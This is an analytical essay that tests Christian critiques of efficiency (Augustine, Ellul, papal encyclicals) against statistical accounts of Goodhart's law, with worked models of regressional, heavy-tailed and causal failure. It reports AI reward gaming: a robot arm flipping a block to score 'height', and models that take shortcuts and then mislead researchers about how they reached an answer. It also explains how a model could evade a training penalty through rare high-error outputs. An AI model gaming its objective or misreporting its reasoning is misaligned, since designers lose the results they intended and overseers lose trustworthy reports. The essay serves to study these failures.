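# What moral critiques of efficiency cannot explain about specification gaming and Goodhart failures

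## What is being compared, and what counts as an explanation?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people use it as a target. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use the term for a family of failures in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose and badly on what they wanted. Christian critics of technological society explain similar failures by arguing that harm follows when people rank efficiency above the goods it ought to serve. Pope Leo XIV restated this view in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which warns against letting "the logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape decisions. The two accounts differ on what would have to change for the failures to stop.

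### A school that steers by scores

A hypothetical school head cares only about whether her pupils learn. She can't see learning directly, so she keeps the teaching methods that raise test scores and drops the rest. After four years, the scores are up, but the children know less mathematics than before.

A moral critic would say that the head, or the system she works in, has mistaken a means for an end. Church Life Journal's *What Comes After the Failure of Technocracy?* applies this diagnosis to whole economies, where people come to treat metrics such as gross domestic product as ends in themselves. A statistician would say that a score reflects learning plus other things, such as familiarity with the format and luck on the day, and that anyone who picks methods by their scores will pick some that raise only the other things. The statistician's explanation does not depend on what the head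 loves or ranks highest.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports something close to this from a large, high-poverty American city district. The district used one commercial test until 1986, then switched to another. Scores were in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national midpoint for third-graders in spring. With the new test, the median school's mathematics score dropped from 4.25 to 3.7, and by 1990 it had climbed to 4.3. The researchers then gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four school months below its 1986 result.

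The drop doesn't quite prove that the children knew less. The old test had also carried high stakes in 1986, so teachers may have coached for it then, and part of the drop may reflect the loss of that coaching. The study shows more firmly that the gains on the new test did not carry over to another test of the same subject. It doesn't establish what the district's officials cared about most. The head's pure motives are an assumption, but not a far-fetched one, since RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* notes that the policymakers behind such testing programmes often believe the programmes improve teaching.

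### Goal, proxy, pressure

The *goal* (V) is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* (U) is the measurable thing she pursues instead. For the head, V is learning and U is the score. The letters come from *New paper*, a post by Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) say in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that any metric is just a proxy for what its users really care about.

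*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for options that score high on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model it with a threshold *c*. Whoever steers the system accepts only states *s* for which U(*s*) ≥ *c*, so a higher *c* means more pressure. A head teacher who tries hundreds of teaching methods and keeps only the top scorer applies much more pressure than one who drops only the worst tenth.

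A *Goodhart failure* is a case where pursuing the proxy weakens or breaks its link to the goal. A good correlation beforehand is no guarantee against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the point in symbols, where π is a policy (a rule for acting) and E is the average result of following it:

$$\pi^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \;\;\not\Rightarrow\;\; \pi^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V]$$

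The policy that does best on the proxy need not be the one that does best on the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal describes outcomes from before anyone selected them by score, and maximising the score changes which outcomes occur.

Specification gaming is the version in which an AI system does the searching. The system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the designer's intent. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block. It is hard to find a disordered priority here, because the designers wanted a stacked block but described it incorrectly.

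### Goodhart's remark and what became of it

The original case was monetary policy. Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, that central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, which they thought they might be able to manage. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdowns, but they seemed worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control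 purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

His later gloss contains two different explanations. The people being controlled have a reason to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities like to show that they have met their targets, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. A moral critic can fairly point to the second explanation, since wanting to look successful is not a very good motive.

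The popular wording came two decades later. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), Keith Hoskin wrote that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. He called this the inevitable corollary of the modern invention of accountability, which is closer to cultural critique than to statistics. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), gave the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

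That claim is stronger than Goodhart's because it drops the word "tend", and it is too strong as a general rule. State school tests in the United States carry consequences for schools, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils, carries few. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares the two from 2009 to 2024 and estimates that scores on the state tests rise faster by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover. The two sets of trends still correlate at between 0.74 and 0.83, so making a test into a target has not, in general, made it useless.

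Goodhart's law describes an outcome, and MIRI lists at least four mechanisms that can produce it:

- *Regressional failure*: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy.
- *Extremal failure*: optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal failure*: raising the proxy does not raise the goal, because the proxy was only a sign of it.
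- *Adversarial failure*: another agent with different aims exploits the fact that someone is using the proxy.

### Sound ends

To compare the accounts fairly, we need a designer whose priorities the moral critic cannot fault. She has *sound ends* if she wants the goal itself, ranks goods correctly, and uses the proxy only because she cannot observe the goal directly. The head teacher qualifies if she would drop the tests as soon as she could observe learning directly, and would never sacrifice a child's education for a cheaper timetable or a higher place in a league table. If there is any sign that she would make such a trade, we cannot use her case as evidence against the critic.

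The definition also has to cover more than the individual. Leo XIV writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that injustice comes from structures and economic systems as well as from people's wrong choices. In *The Encyclical and the Lab*, Lvovsky quotes the encyclical's claim that every technical tool embodies priorities through what it "measures, ignores and optimizes". So a critic could accept that the head is blameless and still find the disorder in her education authority's bonus scheme or in the software that ranks her school. The test case rules out this explanation only if the institution around her also ranks goods rightly.

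The head may have sound ends and still have no idea how well her test will work once she relies on it. Whether that ignorance is itself a moral fault is a separate and harder question.

### Three tests

The *persistence test* is to check whether the failure still happens when the designer's goals are sound. If it does, disordered priorities are not necessary for it.

Most real projects have mixed motives, however, so it also matters what would happen if those motives improved. In the *reform test*, we take a flawed project, correct its ranking of goods, let behaviour change as a result, and check whether the failure is gone. It may be only partly gone. A head teacher who stops caring about league tables may rely less on the scores, and if that removes some of the damage, the moral critic should get credit for explaining that part.

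The *prediction test* is whether someone who holds the account could tell which designs will fail. An explanation that fits every use of a proxy equally well fails this test, because plenty of proxies work tolerably well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that the four mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, for an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities, there is an imperfect proxy that improves on present performance.

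The city district shows that neither account passes this test easily. In mathematics, the median school in 1990 did about six months worse on the old test than on the new one, once Koretz and colleagues had put both on comparable norms. In reading, there was almost no such gap between the medians. The officials and the stakes were the same for both subjects, so the general charge that the district overvalued scores does not explain the difference, unless it overvalued them more in mathematics. The statistician's explanation does somewhat better, because reading scores on the new test had barely risen since 1987 and there was little inflation to find. But no one in 1986 could have used the four mechanisms to predict that mathematics would be the subject to inflate.

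### How a true criticism can fail to explain

Suppose the head is vain after all and wants a prize for her results, so the criticism is true. Suppose also that the head of the next school isn't vain, uses the same test in the same way, and gets the same result. Then vanity made no difference to the gap between scores and learning. To explain a failure, one has to name something that, had it been different, would have prevented the failure or made it milder, whereas a moral criticism of a project only has to be right about how the project ranks goods. A critic might be right about every school, including those where scores track learning well, but in that case the criticism can't explain why the others went wrong.

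Sometimes the moral fault is the cause. Thomas and Uminsky cite scandals in Georgia, Indiana, Texas and several other states in which teachers and principals altered pupils' scores. Honest staff would not have altered them, so the moral explanation fully passes the reform test in these cases.

Education researchers have argued for years over how much of the problem is of this kind. The background is the "Lake Wobegon effect", John Cannell's finding in the 1980s that every American state using nationally normed tests reported itself above average. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attacks researchers who blame high stakes and coaching and who, it objects, deny that deliberate cheating by educators plays any role. It also calls their evidence thin, and its first example is the study of the unnamed district. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con* is just as hostile, yet it accepts that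 score inflation is real and common, so the dispute is over the cause. If cheating accounts for most of the inflation, the moral critic can explain much more of what happens in schools than the statistician allows.

For the 1991 district, at least, some evidence suggests that staff were not altering answer sheets. Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils per subject a parallel form of the new test a few weeks after the official one, and the results came within one school month of the official scores. If staff had altered answer sheets in those classrooms, the official scores should have been well above the researchers' scores. The sample is small, and practice from the first test may have raised the second scores a little. Still, it seems that these pupils had the skills the new test required, and that those skills were narrower than mathematics as a whole.

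### Has anyone made the whole argument?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full account that applies the moral critique to each of the four mechanisms in turn, although the parts exist separately. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that misspecification is inevitable because developers cannot in practice translate their intent perfectly into a formal objective. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure occurs with any inexact measure. Both claims imply that good intentions are not enough, but both papers are about machine learning and metrics.

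On the religious side, Hurd's *Hope for an AI doomer* connects present fears about AI to Pope Francis's criticism of the "technocratic paradigm", his name for letting the logic of technical control and efficiency govern all of life. Häggström's *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* highlights the paragraph where Leo XIV says that calling for the "alignment" of AI with human values cannot be enough. Leo's claim comes close to the subject, but it concerns what alignment leaves out and doesn't explain why a well-meant objective fails. No full statement of the argument is in print, so there is no direct reply to it either, and the critic's best answers have to come from books and encyclicals written for other purposes.

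## What does the Christian critique of efficiency say is wrong?

The critique begins with Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, who held that people go wrong by loving good things in the wrong order. In *The City of God*, he defines virtue as "the order of love" and gives the example of a miser who prefers gold to justice. The fault is the miser's, since gold itself is good. Augustine makes the same point about power earlier in the book, blaming the soul that is too fond of its own power rather than power itself. *Disordered priorities* here means loving or ranking a lesser good above a greater one.

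In *De doctrina christiana*, Augustine also distinguishes enjoying from using. To enjoy a thing is to rest in it for its own sake, and to use it is to employ it to get something else that one rightly wants. He imagines travellers who are miserable abroad and set out for home. They need transport, but come to like the scenery and the motion so much that they stop wanting to arrive.

The miser sees both goods and chooses the lesser, while the travellers start with the right end and lose sight of it on the way. A school head could have either fault. She could knowingly sacrifice a child's education for a better place in the league table, or she could introduce tests to help the children and years later care only about the scores. But neither example covers a traveller who wants to get home the whole time, boards a coach with the right name on the front, and ends up in the wrong town.

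Augustine's standard is very high. In a chapter included in Washington State University's selections from the work, he concludes that people should love one another for God's sake rather than for their own. By that standard, a head who wants learning for its own sake is at fault, and a critic could say that no secular designer has sound ends. But that charge applies to every secular school, so it can't explain why only some go wrong. And a head who taught for the love of God would still be using the same tests, with the same errors. The weaker standard, which requires only that a head rank learning above scores, is more useful for comparing the two accounts.

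### Means without ends

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay Protestant theologian, placed the fault in a whole civilisation rather than in the individual soul. In *The Technological Society* (1954) he defined *technique* as all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient for a given stage of development. Machines are only part of it. A filing system or a training plan for athletes also counts if somebody has worked out the most efficient way to do it. So does the head's habit of keeping whichever teaching methods score best.

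Ellul had already complained about ends in *The Presence of the Kingdom* (1948), where he argued that everything in modern civilisation has become a means and that people no longer know where they are going. Augustine's travellers forget home because they enjoy the ride. In Ellul's account nobody has to enjoy anything. Each office looks for the most efficient next step, and no one has the job of asking what all the steps are for. (He also thought technique had become autonomous, which matters for whether anyone could refuse it.)

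### Three claims under one name

Recent popes have put much of this critique under the heading of the "technocratic paradigm", which covers more than one idea. Yuengert (2026), in *Three Technocratic Paradigms in Catholic Social Teaching*, finds two distinct paradigms in the encyclicals of Benedict XVI and Francis, a technocratic mindset and a free market paradigm, and a third, technocratic governance, in other papal writings. He argues that all three are forms of a more general technological approach to nature and society.

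Yuengert's division helps with the question of where the problem shows up. For a comparison with Goodhart's law, it is more useful to divide the critique by what it says people are doing wrong:

- *The ranking claim*: people put efficiency, or output or profit, above the goods it should serve.
- *The measurement claim*: people take what they can measure for the whole of what there is.
- *The mastery claim*: people are wrong to treat the world as something to bring under their control, whatever they mean to do with it.

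The texts often don't separate faults of ranking from faults of mastery. Millennial's *50 Quotes from Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) opens with a sentence in which Leo XIV criticizes the Tower of Babel as a project that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency", arises from self-affirmation, and tries to reach heaven without God's blessing. The first is a fault of ranking, and the other two are faults of mastery. If the builders had treated every bricklayer well, Leo could still have objected to the tower for its faults of mastery.

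### Efficiency ranked too high

In *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Benedict XVI asks why technical approaches to developing poor countries, such as financial engineering and the removal of tariffs, have had mixed results. Part of his answer is that people who let technology take over confuse ends with means. In business they then think the only criterion is maximum profit, and in politics the consolidation of power. He says development is impossible without upright people, but adds that it needs professional competence as well as moral consistency. This is a careful version of the ranking claim, because it holds that bad priorities can be enough to spoil a project while allowing that upright people can also fail.

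Francis (2015) makes a stronger version of the critique in *Laudato Si'*. He writes that the economy accepts every technological advance with a view to profit and without concern for possible harm to people. In his view, the "deepest roots" of present failures have to do with the direction, goals and meaning of growth. He traces forced labour, the abandonment of the elderly and indifference to the market's "collateral damage" to the same disorder. He also doubts that laws will be enough to protect the environment where the culture is corrupt, because people will treat them as obstacles to avoid. His critique applies even to polluters who have no wish to do harm but care more about something else.

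Francis infers what people rank highest from what they do. He says that those who trust the market to end poverty may not defend the theory in words, but their behaviour shows that "maximizing profits is enough" for them. This is a fair way to catch hypocrites, but it works less well on people who rely on a proxy. For four years, the head who wants learning and keeps the high-scoring methods behaves just like a head who wants only scores, so anyone who judged her by her conduct would probably get her wrong. The two heads behave differently only when somebody shows them that higher scores no longer mean more learning. The head who wants learning then stops using scores to choose methods.

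Leo XIV's warning about efficiency is also mostly about ranking. He objects to efficiency "alone", when nothing stands above it. He draws openly on Augustine, and in the Vatican's English text of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the chapter on AI ends with a part called "Two cities and two loves". *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, reflects a similar order of goods when it addresses readers who believe that technical advances should serve the human person and the common good. Commonweal reports that Francis wanted to judge AI by its effect on human dignity and the common good, with particular attention to people on the margins.

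### Does the vice come before or after the machine?

In his book *AI and Sin* (2025), the Catholic theologian Christopher Reilly argues that AI strongly encourages a vice of instrumental rationality, which then leads AI's developers and users towards acedia. Acedia, often translated as sloth, is one of the seven deadly sins. Thomas Aquinas defined it as sorrow about a spiritual good because that good is divine. In *Instrumentality in Sin and Silicon* (Catholic World Report, March 2026), Reilly describes "instrumentality" as a habit of looking for efficient means to one's own limited purposes while ignoring, or even disdaining, the question of what ends are worth having. Augustine's travellers have something like this habit by the end of their journey.

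Reilly's thesis is that the technology produces the vice in the person. That could be true without explaining why a system defeats its designer's intent. In the same essay he mentions Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes take clever shortcuts to an answer and then mislead researchers about how they reached it, which comes quite close to specification gaming. He explains a related problem, the absurd answers language models give, in purely technical terms that don't require anyone to be slothful. He says the models' makers program them to estimate the most probable answer aggressively and with an air of certainty.

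The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, reviewing the book in Patheos' *AI and Sin* (2025), suggests reversing the order, so that AI gives a person who is already slothful a new way to express acedia rather than creating it. This fits the ranking claim better, because the disordered priority comes first and can explain what someone does with the system. It still doesn't cover a designer who isn't slothful.

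### The measurable taken for the whole

Benedict's best-known line on efficiency, unlike his remarks about profit, is about truth. He writes that when "the sole criterion of truth is efficiency and utility", development is automatically denied. People who ask only how to do things, and never why, come to treat whatever is possible as true. They stop seeing a child's dignity as something real, so they aren't exactly ranking efficiency above it.

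A few pages later, Benedict XVI gives an example that looks very much like a proxy. He says people reduce the self to the psyche and so confuse the health of the soul with emotional well-being. Researchers can measure emotional well-being with a survey, but they have no obvious way to measure the health of the soul. He adds that whatever we know always conceals something beyond the empirical facts. Francis similarly asks for an ecology open to categories beyond the language of mathematics and biology. Francis also makes a larger argument about scientific method as a model for all knowledge, which bears on whether people should optimise at all.

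Reilly's example is a life insurer that uses AI to review an applicant. The system goes through thousands of pieces of personal information and treats the applicant as a set of features normal for people of her class. She never gets to explain what is unusual about her health. In a shorter piece, *AI May Encourage Sin*, Reilly worries that people will make the same mistake about intelligence by reducing it to computation and prediction. The piece refers readers to *Antiqua et Nova*, which, as Commonweal explains, sharply distinguishes artificial from human intelligence.

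The measurement claim and Goodhart's law both start from a measure that leaves something out. Under the measurement claim, the insurer in Reilly's example has a problem if it thinks its data describe the whole applicant. Under Goodhart's law, it may have another problem even if everyone there knows the data are incomplete. Leo XIV's remark about the priorities built into tools fits both the measurement and ranking claims, since a designer can leave something out either because she can't measure it or because she thinks it doesn't matter.

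### The wish for mastery

The mastery claim owes most to Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and philosopher of religion. In *Laudato Si'*, Francis repeats his complaint that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". In this account, people assume that every increase in power is progress, and they justify using it as necessary for utility or security. They forget that someone is responsible for choosing to use it. Francis adds that people with the knowledge and money to use the new powers gain dominance over everyone else.

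Guardini worries about power without responsibility, not power itself. ISCAST, a Christian organisation concerned with science, reproduces a passage from his *Power and Responsibility* (1951) in which he says that the human likeness to God consists in the capacity for power, and that people can't be human without using it. Benedict has a related worry about what he calls Promethean presumption, the idea that humanity can re-create itself through the wonders of technology. Francis wants people to understand their dominion over nature as responsible stewardship.

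So none of these authors holds the mastery claim in its barest form. The closest *Laudato Si'* comes to it may be the story of Saint Francis of Assisi asking his friars always to leave part of their garden untouched, so that wild flowers could grow there and people who saw them would think of God. Growing vegetables is not wrong, and the friars might have ranked vegetables, flowers and God in the right order and still planted the whole garden, so leaving part of it alone was a separate discipline. Pope Francis praises the saint for refusing to turn reality into an object for use and control.

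This critique does not reject technology. Pope Francis expresses gratitude for modern medicine and engineering, praises the beauty of aircraft and skyscrapers, and says that nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age. On genetic modification, he notes that the risks may come from improper or excessive use of the techniques rather than from the techniques themselves. Benedict calls technology a response to God's command to till and keep the land. The Vatican's note says the Church encourages science and technology, Millennial's selection includes Leo's line that technology can heal, connect and educate, and Reilly grants that AI promises many practical benefits. Ellul is much gloomier, but he was describing technique and had no plan to abolish it.

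These critics accept so much technology that they need a way to tell good uses from bad ones. Augustine says that the fault is in the miser and not in the gold, which implies that a better man could handle the same gold safely. Anyone who applies the ranking claim to technology seems to need a similar account, in which people with better priorities could use the same tool without the harm.

### A sawmill that trades fingers for boards

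Sometimes that is exactly what would happen. Suppose a sawmill has a guard on its main saw that slows the line by a tenth. The manager knows from years of injury records that without the guard, a worker will probably lose a finger every other year. He takes it off anyway. Output goes up, and eighteen months later a worker loses a finger.

The ranking claim explains this well. The manager ranked extra boards above a worker's hand, and if he had ranked them the other way, he would have left the guard on and the worker would still have the finger. The claim can also be used to predict behavior, since someone who knew how the managers of ten similar mills ranked output and safety could make a good guess at which of them would remove their guards. If the manager acted only because the owner would otherwise have sacked him, the critic can make the same argument about the owner. Francis gives a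 milder example, in which firms cut production costs by replacing workers with machines, and calls this "bad business for society".

But nothing in the sawmill is a Goodhart failure. The manager wanted boards, counted boards, and got more of them. His injury records were accurate too. Each measure kept tracking what it stood for, so none of the four mechanisms applies. The ranking claim is strongest when someone knows what harm a decision will do and accepts it.

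A second manager wants the safest guard he can buy to protect his workers' hands, so he tries twelve models for a year on twelve saws and orders the one with the fewest injuries. Part of that model's good record is likely to be luck, and he may have passed over a better guard that had a bad year. If more people get hurt as a result, he needs better advice about evidence. He already values safety above output, as a critic of efficiency would tell him to.

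This is why the four mechanisms bear mainly on the ranking claim. A designer with sound ends has already made the correction that the ranking claim implies. If the failure still happens to her, that is consistent with Benedict's careful version, because he said that competence was necessary too, but it is a problem for Francis's stronger version, in which the deepest roots of our failures lie in our goals. Her case counts only partly against the measurement claim, because she knows that her proxy isn't all she wants but still relies on it. It hardly counts against the mastery claim, because she is still trying to bring something under control, and someone who thinks that is the mistake won't be surprised that her good intentions didn't help.

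## Why do imperfect measures mislead designers with sound ends?

The mill manager who bought the best-scoring of twelve saw guards cared about the right thing, but luck in the injury records may still have misled him. A simple model of this problem, called regressional failure, shows how much any designer loses to such luck when picking from a list by an imperfect score. With the same numbers, a small change in what the designer does produces causal failure.

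### The best of a hundred methods

Suppose the head teacher tries a hundred teaching methods. V is what a method really adds to her pupils' learning, and the score U is V plus an error X:

$$U = V + X$$

V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An average method therefore has V = 0, and the test is unbiased because its error raises a method's score as often as it lowers it.

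For a method with score U, the expected learning and the expected error must add up to U. V and X have the same distribution, so there is no reason to credit either with more of the score than the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] + \mathbb{E}[X \mid U] = U \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \frac{U}{2}$$

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have variance 2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. On average, half of that, about 1.77, is learning, and the rest is luck. If the head could see V, she would pick a method worth about 2.51 on average.

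| Methods tried | Expected top score (U) | Expected learning from that method (V) | Expected learning if she could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and learning widens as she tries more methods, but learning keeps rising too. If she took the 3.55 at face value, she will be disappointed but not harmed, because a method picked at random would have added nothing on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the same formula for any pair of variances and note that the goal would always rise with the proxy if this were the only problem.

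Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this disappointment its name. It doesn't depend on the bell curve, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows with a short proof. Let *k* be the method the head chooses and *m* the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_k - U_k \;\le\; V_k - U_m \;\le\; V_m - U_m$$

The first step holds because *k* has the highest score, and the second because *m* has the highest true value. With an unbiased test, the right-hand side is zero on average. On average, then, the chosen method's true value is no higher than its score, and it is lower whenever she has some chance of choosing wrongly.

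The shortfall can be large. Smith and Winkler, who named the curse, simulated a choice among three options whose scores had errors with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1. When the options are equally good, the chosen one falls 0.85 short of its score on average. When each option is better than the next by 1, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, and published a correction (2007) after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation.

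Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. Given only the scores, the head was right to choose the highest-scoring option.

### Discounting the scores

If the head knows all this, she can halve every score so that her expectations are right on average. But halving doesn't change the order of the list, so she picks the same method and still gets 1.77. A second test with independent errors would also give her an unbiased forecast, provided she used one test to choose and the other to predict.

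Discounting can change her choice when some scores are noisier than others. With an error variance of σ², the expected learning is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \frac{U}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose one method scored 3 in a single small class, with an error variance of 1, and another scored 2.5 across several classes, with an error variance of 0.25. Dividing each score by 1 plus its error variance gives an estimated value of 3/2 = 1.5 for the first method and 2.5/1.25 = 2.0 for the second, so the designer should choose the second method even though it scored lower.

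A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten closed boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. The other nine have labels with large random errors, and the highest of these is 60. Each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than someone who picks the box with the reliable label.

Even errors of the same kind can reverse the order if they don't follow a bell curve. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest an error that is either +10 or −10 with equal odds, with V still a standard normal. A score of 10.5 then almost certainly means V = 0.5, and a score of −8 almost certainly means V = 2.

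*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by correctly discounted scores does at least as well, on average, as choosing by raw ones. But discounting correctly is hard, because the head has to know how widely the true values vary and how noisy each score is. If she is wrong about either, the guarantee no longer holds. Demski and Garrabrant add that the calculation is often infeasible in practice.

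### When the errors have heavy tails

So far, more searching has always brought more learning. That can stop when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

Suppose the clerk who types in the scores makes a slip once in a thousand entries, and a slip adds anything up to 1,000 to the score. With 100 methods there are probably no slips, and the head can expect about 1.6 in learning. With 10,000 methods there are about ten slips. The method with the biggest slip almost always wins, and on average it adds nothing. By trying a hundred times as many methods, she has ended up with an average one. (These slips have a ceiling, so strictly the tail isn't heavy, but over this range it behaves as if it were.)

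Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If V and X are independent and the tail of X is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of V, then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge c] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

If the error is heavy-tailed, the benefit of selecting disappears as the cut-off *c* rises, because a very high total usually means that the error alone is enormous. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, expected V instead grows without bound. With light tails, a very high total usually means that both parts are fairly large.

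Kwa and colleagues also show that a common precaution, penalising a language model during training for straying from its original behaviour, can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. The model can behave as before almost all the time and, with probability *c/t*, produce an output whose error adds *t* to its score. This raises its average score by about *c* however large *t* is, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

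El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and goal among only the options that score above a cutoff on the proxy. In the *weak* form of the law, this correlation falls to about zero, and further optimisation is useless. In the *strong* form, it turns negative, and further optimisation does harm. When the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. When the errors are exponential and the goal is bounded between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches zero at a definite point, after which the goal stays level.

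The strong form appears when the goal is bounded in this way and the errors follow a power law, meaning that the chance of an error falls only as a power of its size. Expected V first rises with the cut-off, then falls back to its average without selection. Suppose the cut-off is 10 and the density of errors falls as the fourth power of their size. A perfect method, with V = 1, needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and a useless one, with V = 0, needs at least 10. Under this power law, errors above a given level exceed it by half that level on average. The perfect methods that pass therefore have an average score of 14.5, and the useless ones have an average score of 15.

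El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb based on this result, that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive even if proxy and goal correlate at 0.99. The rule depends heavily on the goal being bounded. When they let the goal follow a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error's, the strong effect in their plotted example began only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores.

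Most of these results assume that error and goal are independent. The failure of the training penalty doesn't need that assumption, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a worst case without it, in which the error's tail varies with the goal and the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy fades, which they call the benign form. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and the goal sinks to its minimum. In that case it sinks faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail's thickness alone isn't enough to judge the danger.

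To find out which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues tested two *reward models*, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. One scored 16,000 chatbot answers, and the scores looked roughly normal. Its results on random strings of text were less clear. The evidence suggests light tails, but both models were small, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors are independent of the goal.

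### Does regressional failure belong on the list?

Some readers of the four-part list object that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law. In the bell-curve model, an extra point of score means half a point of learning on average, for top scorers as for everyone else, so the score is as good a measure as it ever was. On this view, the model only restates the obvious fact that people can't perfectly optimise something they measure imperfectly.

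The objection is right about the half point, but the correlation between score and learning does weaken, from about 0.71 across all methods to about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers. A head who compared only her finalists would learn little from their scores about which was best. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship, and a fall to 0.30 is perhaps not a collapse. With heavy-tailed errors, the relationship does collapse, even though the equation is still U = V + X.

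Regressional failure may also have played a part in Goodhart's original case. The central banks had picked monetary aggregates for their past stability, some of which was probably luck, so the aggregates were likely to become less stable even if nobody had tried to control them.

It seems fair to call regressional failure the mildest kind of Goodhart failure. The label matters little to the moral critique, because the head gets 1.77 instead of 2.51 whatever we call the difference.

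### Pouring water into the rain gauge

Up to now the head has only chosen among methods. Suppose she instead sets out to raise the scores in her own classrooms. Let Z be the quality of the teaching, and let *a* be the pupils' familiarity with the format of the test. Good teaching is a common cause of learning and of scores, while familiarity affects only the scores:

$$V = Z, \qquad U = Z + a$$

If Z and *a* are independent standard normals, the correlation between score and learning is

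$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z+a,\,Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Z+a)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

This is the earlier model with *a* in place of X. A statistician who had only a table of past scores and past learning couldn't tell the two situations apart. If the head *observes* a classroom that scores 2 points above average, she should expect 1 extra point of learning there. If she *intervenes* and adds enough test practice to raise *a* by 2, U goes up by 2 but V doesn't change, whereas selecting the best of 100 gave her a gain in learning half as large as the gain in score.

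A farmer who finds 20 millimetres of water in his rain gauge has good reason to think his fields are wet. If he pours the water in himself, he gets the same reading but his fields stay dry. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. These examples sound silly because everyone knows that rain fills gauges and leads people to carry umbrellas. It is much harder to know why a test score rose, since an hour spent on old exam papers might teach mathematics or only the layout of the questions.

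*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, argues that a proxy under optimisation should be judged by whether improvements in it continue to come with improvements in the target. A high past correlation doesn't establish that they will. The head would need to check whether the classes that got extra practice also do better on some other test.

### Why chatbots learned to ramble

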